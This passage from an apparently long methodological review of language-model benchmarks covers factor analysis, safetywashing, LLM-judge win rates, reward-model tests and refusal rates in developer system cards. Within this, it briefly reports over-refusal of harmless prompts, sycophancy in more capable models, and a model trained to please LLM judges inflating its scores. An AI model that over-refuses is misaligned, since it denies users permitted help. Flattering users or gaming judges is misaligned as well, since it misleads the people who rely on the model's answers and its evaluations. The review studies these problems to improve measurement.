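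Collecting scores from more models would not reveal the mistake. If every developer adopted the method, all scores on the first benchmark would rise by 6 points and the correlation would stay at 0.9. If a random half of them adopted it, the correlation would fall only to 0.86.

Correlating gains across methods would be more informative than correlating scores across models. As a rough estimate, the gains of the fifteen methods in the earlier table of retests correlate at 0.86 between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but this depends heavily on the two largest gains, from DAPO and OpenThinker-32B. Without those two, the correlation is 0.45, and with only thirteen methods left, the true correlation could easily be zero. So even between two years of the same contest, a modest gain on one test doesn't reliably predict the gain on the other.

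### Separating general from specific gains

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated real counterparts of G, A and B. They used the answers of more than 4,000 open models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Their model extends the item-response curve with a second ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, s is its skill specific to the item's benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ set how much g and s matter for that item. Hardy and colleagues then estimated how g and each s vary with a model's size and type of training, allowing for differences between the people and organisations that submitted the models.

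The table shows three of the six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and MuSR tests reasoning about long stories. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a more stable estimate.

| Ability | Effect of ten times more parameters | Effect of a chat template or instruction tuning |
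|---|---|---|
| General factor | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| Specific to BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| Specific to IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | +1.82 (0.99) |
| Specific to MuSR | +0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |

Larger models did better on BIG-Bench Hard because they were better in general. Neither size nor any type of training in the data reliably affected the skill specific to that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues suggest this is because its 23 tasks are so varied. A gain on BIG-Bench Hard may still fail to transfer if a developer trains a model on a few of its task types, and this would hardly show in the survey results if few of the 4,000 models had such training.

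IFEval shows nearly the opposite pattern. Model size had little effect on the skill specific to IFEval, but models with a chat template or instruction tuning did much better on that skill and slightly worse on the general factor. A gain on IFEval after instruction tuning is therefore weak evidence of a gain elsewhere. Part of the effect may come from how the chat template formats the prompt rather than from training, since prompt formatting also affected scores in the retests.

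Instruction tuning was associated with lower MuSR-specific skill, which Hardy and colleagues describe as a possible "alignment tax". The reliability of this estimate is only 0.47, and it compares different models rather than the same models before and after tuning. They also write that larger models have slightly less of this skill, but their table shows a small positive effect with a reliability close to zero. The trade-off is a reasonable hypothesis that could be tested by running both benchmarks on one model before and after tuning it.

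The specific factors also don't match their names neatly. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible versions of their model often still fitted well. Some of what the items share beyond general ability is therefore common to different benchmarks, perhaps because the benchmarks use the same answer formats.

### Near-equal models

Correlations between benchmarks shrink when the models being compared are similar, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. In the example with G, A and B, suppose a researcher compares only leading models, and the standard deviation of G among them is 3, a third of what it was. Each score now has a variance of 3² + 3² = 18, the covariance is 9, and the correlation is 0.5. If the leading models all had the same G, the correlation would be zero. The benchmarks are unchanged, but specific skills account for more of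 the variation in scores because the models differ less in general ability.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern at the top of the leaderboard. Across all models, the ordinary ranking and a ranking by g alone correlated at 0.86. Yet only one model in the top 1 percent of the ordinary ranking was also in the top 1 percent by g, although about 90 percent stayed in the top tenth. Near the top, a little benchmark-specific skill or noise is enough to reorder the models.

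*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows that a dominant first component can hide such disagreements. In its data on cybersecurity tests, the first component explained 95 percent of the variation. But two suites that scored the same ten models on rating software vulnerabilities produced rankings that agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.29. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.29 means about 65 percent of pairs agree if there are no ties. The two suites extracted and scored answers differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

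Krakauer gives the most direct figures for change over time, but they are weak evidence. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialised reasoning models. Restriction of range or ceiling effects on older tests such as GSM8K would also produce a fall. With only four models, even unrelated scores would give a first component of around 60 percent, so the 64 percent figure provides very little information about the newer models.

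### Giving every model the same preparation

Two benchmarks may also rank models differently because some models have had more practice for one of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Before running each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice examples for that benchmark.

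Before this preparation, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ordered about 76 percent of model pairs the same way. Afterwards it was 0.76, or about 88 percent of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs, and the first component explained 86 percent of the variation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what a model can achieve after fine-tuning, and that much of the usual disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation.

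A method that mainly gives a model practice for one benchmark may raise its score only on that benchmark. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, looked for this effect in published reasoning methods, including LIMR, Oat-Zero and LUFFY. They prepared each model in two stages. The first was reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, to teach the format. In the second, the model answered the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewarded the most common answer to each, without using the answer key.

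In the published scores, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model received the preparation, the gap almost disappeared, but R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many gains from reasoning training reflect familiarity with the task.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model received training similar to that of the models it caught up with. The published methods may have taught little reasoning, or the preparation may have taught the base model about as much as they did. Low baselines probably also inflated the original 27-point gap, as they did in several of the retests. Still, if a method's advantage disappears once the base model has had one labelled question and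 some practice, the results don't show that the method's more elaborate rewards or data were needed.

Preparing all models equally might also discourage developers from tuning them for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this preparation leads competing developers to a single stable outcome, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality. But Zhang and colleagues note that testing without preparation remains useful for judging a model that people will use as it is.

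### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They ran PCA on the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The first component explained 70.8 percent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

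The table gives some correlations as percentages, so 78.7 percent means 0.787. For the two calibration measures, the correlation is with accuracy on MMLU.

| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies, scored by an LLM judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies users prefer | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
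| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Brier score | Confidence and accuracy together | 95.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

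MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rank models much as capability tests do, but more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they estimate that about half of the benchmarks they examined allow it. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

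With only 26 models, the individual correlations are uncertain. If every model had a score, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.81 for Chatbot Arena and from about −0.12 to 0.60 for CrowS-Pairs. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family are not independent. The difference between MT-Bench and sycophancy is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the benchmarks between them is less certain.

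Two measures can correlate highly across models even when improving one doesn't improve the other. The Brier score, for example, follows accuracy almost perfectly across models because it penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. But a developer can recalibrate one model by making all its probabilities less extreme, which can improve its Brier score without changing its preferred answers, and therefore its accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Similarly, MT-Bench's correlation of 78.7 percent doesn't mean that a method that raises one model's MT-Bench score has made that model more capable.

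Newer studies find less consistent links between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of safety tests for agents, capability and results on misalignment tests correlated at −0.45 among the original 21 models but at 0.07 among 19 models added in July 2026. The combined estimate was −0.16, and its interval included −0.45. Capability correlated at 0.34 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) across 41 models. Among models from the same organisation, both correlations were weak on average and varied in sign, so differences between developers may matter more than capability.

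Safety benchmarks may not agree with one another either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, but tests of the same safety concept did not. It notes that a concept such as fairness may have several separate parts, so it doesn't treat the disagreement as a sign that the tests are badly made. However, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describe safety benchmarks as heavily correlated and often redundant. This may be because they studied only eight benchmarks, which could include several tests of much the same behaviour. Either way, a gain on one safety test should not count as a general gain in safety until other tests confirm it.

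### Why a property that tracks capability can still matter

In their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues advise researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." If truthfulness improves as models grow, they argue, safety researchers should work on something else.

A property can follow capability closely and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer wrong drug doses is safer, whatever made it more accurate. Ren and colleagues would probably agree, since their argument is about where extra research does the most good. But a high correlation doesn't show that scale will solve the problem. If successively more capable models made dangerous errors in 5, 4 and 3 percent of cases, safety and capability would have a perfect rank correlation, but 3 percent might still be far too many.

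The correlation also reflects how developers have trained models so far. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have often had more safety training. Safety work may therefore cause part of a high correlation, and if so, it would be a mistake to stop that work because the property "comes with scale".

Greater capability can also make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on TruthfulQA but also knew more about biological and chemical weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

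An obvious safeguard when testing a method is to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues consider requiring this comparison but doubt that the requirement will hold, because researchers have often dropped such controls once a benchmark became popular. Even with this comparison, the method itself may make the model more capable. Running a few capability benchmarks before and after applying the method would help to check for this. If a truthfulness score rises by 5 points and the capability scores stay the same, greater general capability is unlikely to explain the rise.

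## Benchmarks for preference-trained assistants

Many requests to an assistant, such as those for travel advice or a cover letter, have no single right answer that a program could check. Researchers therefore usually test preference training by asking an LLM judge to compare the trained model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, with ties usually counting as half.

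Arena-Hard contains 500 difficult prompts that people sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. For each prompt, an LLM judge writes its own answer, compares two models' answers and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, because judges tend to favour the answer in one position.

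| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None, as the judge gives marks | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini for the hard prompts | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 |

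These benchmarks quickly became the main evidence for new methods. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on training methods and datasets. Seven of the ten from 2024 relied only on LLM judges in their main text, compared with one of the nine earlier papers.

### When the reference model ages

A common model of such contests, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each system a strength:

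chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − r)))

Here s is the strength of the tested model and r is the strength of the reference. This is the same item-response curve, with the reference's strength in place of an item's difficulty, so a weak reference produces a ceiling effect. A method that adds 0.5 to a model's strength raises a win rate of 50 percent to 62 percent, but raises one of 83 percent only to 89 percent. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash already scored 83.0 percent on the first Arena-Hard.

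A reference model that is too strong also hides differences between the other models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings. The best reference, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.96, and the weak Llama 4 Maverick did about as badly as o3.

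When two models are compared against the same reference model, only prompts on which they get different verdicts help to separate them. On average, verdicts differed on 61 percent of prompts with o3-mini as the reference and 45 percent with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that, to detect that one model wins 55 percent of these prompts, a benchmark needs about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini and 1,370 with o3, compared with the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0.

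A reference should therefore be about as strong as the models it is meant to distinguish, so researchers have to replace it as those models improve. Scores against the old and new references are not directly comparable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference in the Arena-Hard procedure, and a 40 percent win rate against that model indicates a much stronger model than 40 percent against the GPT-4 of 2023. Researchers cannot reliably convert one score into the other, because a judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. To score older models on the new scale, they would have to compare those models' answers with the new reference's.

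When testing a method, researchers can use the baseline as the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this direct comparison where a natural one exists. However strong the newest models are, a method that has no effect would then win 50 percent of the time, and small differences are easiest to detect near that rate.

### When the judge changes

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) points out that most of these benchmarks use a closed model as the judge. The model's owner can change it without notice or retire it, as OpenAI decided to do with GPT-4o, and nobody can then reproduce the old scores.

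*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how the judge affects scores on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini throughout. In three runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between two runs, the outcome (a win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2 percent of prompts on average. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total score, but GPT-4.1 mini still ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

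In an earlier set of runs, replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3 percent of outcomes, about twice as many as repeating the run with GPT-4.1. Instructing GPT-4.1 to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 percent and lowered the score by 4.1 points.

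A paper that compares its new score with a baseline published under another judge could thus report a gain or loss of four points that comes only from the change of judge. Scoring both models with the same judge removes this general shift, but not the judge's bias toward the style that the method teaches.

### Whether judged wins carried over to other tests

Feuer and colleagues ran an early test of whether wins on Arena-Hard carry over to other benchmarks. They combined 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 items in all, into SOS-Bench, which scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately. All its questions have known answers.

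The comparison covers five preference-training methods, each applied to Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the UltraChat conversations. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to score them. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
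|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

All five methods more than doubled the win rate, and four lowered the world knowledge score. IPO had the highest win rate and the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. Across the methods, win rate has a rank correlation of −0.9 with each of those two scores. With so few methods, chance would produce a correlation that strong, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time.

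The loss of knowledge is better established than the loss of instruction following. Feuer and colleagues report 95 percent intervals of about ±0.5 points for knowledge and ±3.5 points for instruction following, so a two-point drop in instruction following could be noise.

The baseline is uncertain here too. Another table in the paper lists the same starting model's win rate as 9.2 percent, which reduces DPO's gain from 9.4 points to 4.6. DPO's safety score also differs between the two tables, at 46.8 (below the baseline) in one and 48.5 (above it) in the other.

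Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following, but their results vary with the starting model. Applying DPO to a model trained on the Magpie dataset raised both its win rate, from 18.0 to 40.8 percent, and its safety score, from 43.9 to 48.9, while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. Knowledge scores fell in all three of their DPO comparisons, and the win rates did not reflect this loss.

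BBQ, a test of social bias, may dominate the safety score because it supplies 58,500 of the roughly 129,000 safety items. Another component, WMDP, counts wrong answers about dangerous subjects as safe, so a model that knows less about those subjects can score as safer.

### What the judges rewarded

To find out why win rates rose, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across models and four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a high overall rating may itself raise an answer's scores on every criterion.

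They then altered the answers of the model trained with Magpie and DPO and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13 percent. Making the answers concise lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent.

These changes differed in size. A sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence, and most users would dislike it too, while a false statement may be one line in a long answer. In the paper's printed example, the concise version also dropped some useful explanation, such as examples of the data processing that a question might need. GPT-4o-mini was a cheaper substitute for the usual judge, and a stronger judge might catch more errors. Even so, a judge that takes off only 13 percent when every answer contains a new mistake is poor at detecting whether training has made a model less accurate.

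### What length and style control correct

Judges, like people, tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled score, and Arena-Hard a style-controlled one that also covers formatting. The idea is to estimate how much these features affect the verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (s − r) + c × (difference in length or formatting)

The benchmark estimates c from many comparisons, then reports the win rate the model would have if the difference were zero.

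Correcting for answer length can change AlpacaEval scores substantially. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the correction lowers Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 71.7 to 53.9 percent and raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0 to 46.5 percent, shrinking the gap between them from about 40 points to about 7. A method that mainly made answers longer could gain many points on the raw score but few on the length-corrected score.

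Style control does not correct for tone, confident wording or a judge's bias toward answers that resemble its own. It can't detect a false statement that replaces a true one of the same length. It can also overcorrect for length by penalizing answers that are longer because they cover more of what the user asked.

Controlling for length or style did not make benchmark scores agree better with human preferences. Across 23 models, length control lowered AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.76 to 0.75, and style control lowered Arena-Hard's from 0.91 to 0.88, even though the Chatbot Arena ranking was also style-controlled. These differences are too small to show that the controls make agreement worse.

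### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The same study introduced AlignEval, which scores a model by how well it judges other models' answers. It has 2,671 comparisons, with GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplying the correct verdicts, so testing a new model doesn't require a judge. Liu and colleagues had found that models that wrote better answers were usually better judges. With GPT-4o as the standard, rankings of 15 models by writing and by judging correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts.

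That figure depends on dropping every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its choice when the answers swapped places. These made up 50.7 percent of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58.3 percent on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o could not declare a tie, so many of the reversals probably involved answers of similar quality.

The table shows how well each benchmark's ranking of 23 models matched the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking of April 2025. IFEval uses programs to score responses, and MixEval compares short answers with reference answers.

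| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient marking) | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.89 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.86 |
| MixEval | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.75 |

Liu and colleagues report that all alignment benchmarks now correlate less with Chatbot Arena than at their release, especially AlpacaEval and MixEval. They suggest that the stronger models in their sample are harder to rank. The correlation also depends on which Chatbot Arena ranking is used. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reaches a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking without style control.

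Much of the benchmarks' remaining agreement with Chatbot Arena comes from separating strong models from weak ones. Among Arena's eleven highest-ranked models, the paper's scores give a correlation with Arena of 0.51 for Arena-Hard and 0.38 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. With so few models, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Comparing models of similar strength would lower the correlations this way even if the judges were as good as before. The low correlations still matter because a preference-training method seldom changes a model by more than the gap between neighbours on such a list.

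### Harder successors

Arena-Hard v2.0 has new prompts and a stronger reference model, so a lower score than on v0.1 doesn't show how much harder the prompts are. The best models again have room to score higher, but small models now score too close to zero to compare well. The 8-billion-parameter baseline in the SOS-Bench experiments won 4.4 percent of comparisons with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and would probably win almost none against o3-mini.

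The new version predicts people's votes only moderately well. Even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared all 22 models directly with one another, the resulting rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.33 to 0.51 with Chatbot Arena, depending on the judge. The best judge therefore ordered about three-quarters of model pairs the same way people did.

Other benchmarks test reward models, which score answers during RLHF and so determine what the assistant learns. *RewardBench* (2024) checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. That paper proposes a rival benchmark, but its finding is still a serious concern because the main purpose of such a test is to help choose a good reward model.

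*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. Part of this drop comes from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of the 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model that ranks the good answer above a single bad one 90 percent of the time would rank it above all three only 73 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent, a drop of 17 points without any harder prompts. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new version correlate highly with performance in use. This correlation matters more than the lower scores because the original had failed in this respect.

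IFEval, a test of instruction following, also has a successor, IFBench. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), IFBench has 58 types of instruction, compared with 25 in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of instruction types and generalise poorly to others. It acknowledges that some of IFBench's instructions may seem contrived, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves its users badly.

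*VerIF* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trained a model on five broad kinds of instruction, using rewards from both programs and an LLM, and the model improved on most IFEval instruction types, including some absent from its training. But its results on another test, CFBench, suggest that part of the gain was specific to IFEval. Removing the program checks in one version of the training lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2 percent but raised the CFBench score from 72 to 73. Removing the LLM's checks instead lowered both scores, to 74.7 and 59 percent. Judged by IFEval alone, the two kinds of reward would have seemed about equally useful.

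It may also be possible to judge answers to old benchmarks more finely instead of replacing the benchmarks. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges use knockout tournaments to rank the answers of eight strong models on GSM8K, MMLU and two other saturated benchmarks. The rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair. The tournament is therefore a good shortcut, but the full pairwise rankings it was compared with also came from LLM judges. On GSM8K, ranking the models by correct answers gave a correlation of −0.57 with the full pairwise ranking. If nearly all the answers are right, the judge must be ranking them on something other than correctness, which could well be style.

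### Is human preference the target?

Defenders of win rates can reply that an assistant exists to give people answers they like. Users care about tone and clarity, and for open-ended requests there may be no better standard than which of two answers they prefer. On this view, a judge that agrees with people is valid, and the SOS-Bench results show only that knowledge tests measure something else.

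The high correlations with Chatbot Arena don't establish that people would prefer a particular method's output whenever a judge does, and they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. IFEval matches the Chatbot Arena ranking as well as Arena-Hard does, though it checks things like word counts and doesn't compare the quality of answers. When models differ widely in general ability, almost any reasonable test will rank them much as people do. MT-Bench scores also follow general ability closely.

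Agreement on individual answers is a more direct test. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes on English prompts answered by 20 popular recent models. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.17. When the researchers labelled 200 comparisons themselves, their agreement with the votes was only 0.2. This partly supports the defence, because a judge predicts a stranger's vote almost as well as another person does. It also suggests that votes between strong models depend heavily on taste and chance.

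The defence is weakest when developers train a model to please a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small reasoning judge. With style control, the model won 90.8 percent of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, just behind o3 at 92.4 percent. It also came second, with 86.2 percent, on the hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics. Before such training, the same model ranked 20th of 23 on Chatbot Arena in Liu and colleagues' data. It probably learned to write what judges reward, which worked on the benchmark's judge as well as the one used in training. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have become one of the best at these tasks.

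Even a judge that always agreed with users would make the same mistakes they do. Users often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, and they may like a harmful answer that they asked for. If people also prefer the trained model to its baseline, a higher win rate is good evidence that users will like it more, but it is not evidence that the model has become more truthful or safer.

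## Safety and alignment tests in developers' reports

Developers usually publish a system card with a leading model, a long report on the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. System cards provide observational evidence, because successive models differ in size, data and many training methods. A change in score between two models therefore can't be credited to any one method. Part of the change may come from greater general capability, which correlates with many safety scores.

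Refusal tests are the easiest to trace from card to card because developers run them for every model. One test measures how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests, and another measures how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Developers need both because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

### Harder versions of two refusal tests

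Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes both of the company's standard tests as saturated and introduces harder versions. The standard tests used 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the harder ones, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all. It made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications.

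In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeated the harder tests with 1,000 prompts per area. The harder tests are only in English, so the table also gives English scores for the standard tests.

| Model | Card | Harmless responses to harmful requests, standard | The same, harder | Refusals of harmless requests, standard | The same, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
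| Haiku 4.5 | February | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | February | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Opus 4.5 | February | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | February | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.6 | April | 98.37% | 99.19% | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | April | 98.00% | 99.27% | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| Mythos Preview | April | 97.64% | 99.14% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

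The harder version of the harmful-request test did not widen the range of scores. In the February card, the best and worst models are 0.88 points apart on both versions, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the harder one.

The extra prompts made the measurement more precise. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points on the harder version, a difference Anthropic reports as statistically significant. Detecting a gap that small takes about 120,000 answers per model, by the formula used earlier for separate sets of items. But Anthropic's staff compared the two models' answers and found no meaningful difference in safety, so the added precision did not help them choose between the models.

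The harder harmless-request test separated models that had scored similarly on the standard version, and it reversed their order. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused 0.04 percent of the standard English prompts, less than either Opus model. They refused 8.50 and 6.01 percent of the harder prompts, respectively, far more than either Opus model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 treated a detailed justification as a sign of deception. When a prompt described a medical student preparing a talk on chemical exposure and asked for common symptoms, Sonnet 4.5 declined and Opus 4.6 answered.

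However, this test was already saturated for Opus 4.6, the model whose card introduced it. Opus 4.6 did better on it than on the standard test. Anthropic suggests this is because the harder version is only in English and leaves out high-yield explosives, a topic that made the model more cautious. Both scores in the table are for English, so language can't explain the gap between them. If the standard test gives its 15 areas equal weight, Opus 4.6 would have to refuse about 5 percent of harmless questions about explosives to account for the gap, which is plausible.

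By April, the standard harmful-request test separated the newest models better than the harder one did. On the standard test, Mythos Preview scored 97.84 percent across all seven languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.53 and Opus 4.6 scored 99.27, with margins of error of about 0.1 points. On the harder test, the three models were within 0.13 points of one another, and none of the differences was significant.

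Anthropic added requests about illegal and controlled substances to the standard test. Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25 percent of them, compared with less than 5 percent for Opus 4.6. The two models' overall scores differ by only 1.4 points, so an average across subjects can hide a large failure in one of them. Adding the new subject revealed more than rewriting requests on the old ones did.

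Changes to the tests also make it risky to compare scores from different cards. Opus 4.6 scored 99.11 percent on the standard English test in February and 98.37 percent in April, so its measured failure rate nearly doubled even though the model was the same. Comparisons within either card are safer because Anthropic reran the older models for each one.

In the April card's tests of longer conversations, Mythos Preview's results were within the margin of error of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's on every subject except suicide and self-harm. On that subject, all three models responded harmlessly to more than 99.4 percent of single requests, but in longer conversations the share of appropriate responses was 94 percent for Mythos Preview, 76 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 64 percent for Opus 4.6. The margins of error imply only about 50 conversations per model, but that was enough to establish the 30-point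 gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the scoring to look for faults it had noticed in Sonnet 4.6, so part of the gap may come from testing older models for their known weaknesses.

Tests of agents were also less saturated. After Anthropic added 12 harder cases to a test of malicious requests to its programming tool, Mythos Preview refused 96.7 percent of the requests, Opus 4.6 refused 83.3 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9 percent.

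Newer models have not steadily improved on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It also found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agentic tests less often than any other model compared. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noticed some decline on the conduct tests of Anthropic's November models too, but this did not worry him because most of the scores were still very high.

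### When a score near 100 percent is the goal

Once models solve nearly every problem on a mathematics benchmark, researchers move on to harder problems. A refusal test, however, measures something the developer wants the model to do every time, so a score near 100 percent may simply mean that the training worked. Even a small failure rate can matter a great deal. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent gains less than a point but makes 90 percent fewer mistakes.

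A test without a single failure still leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

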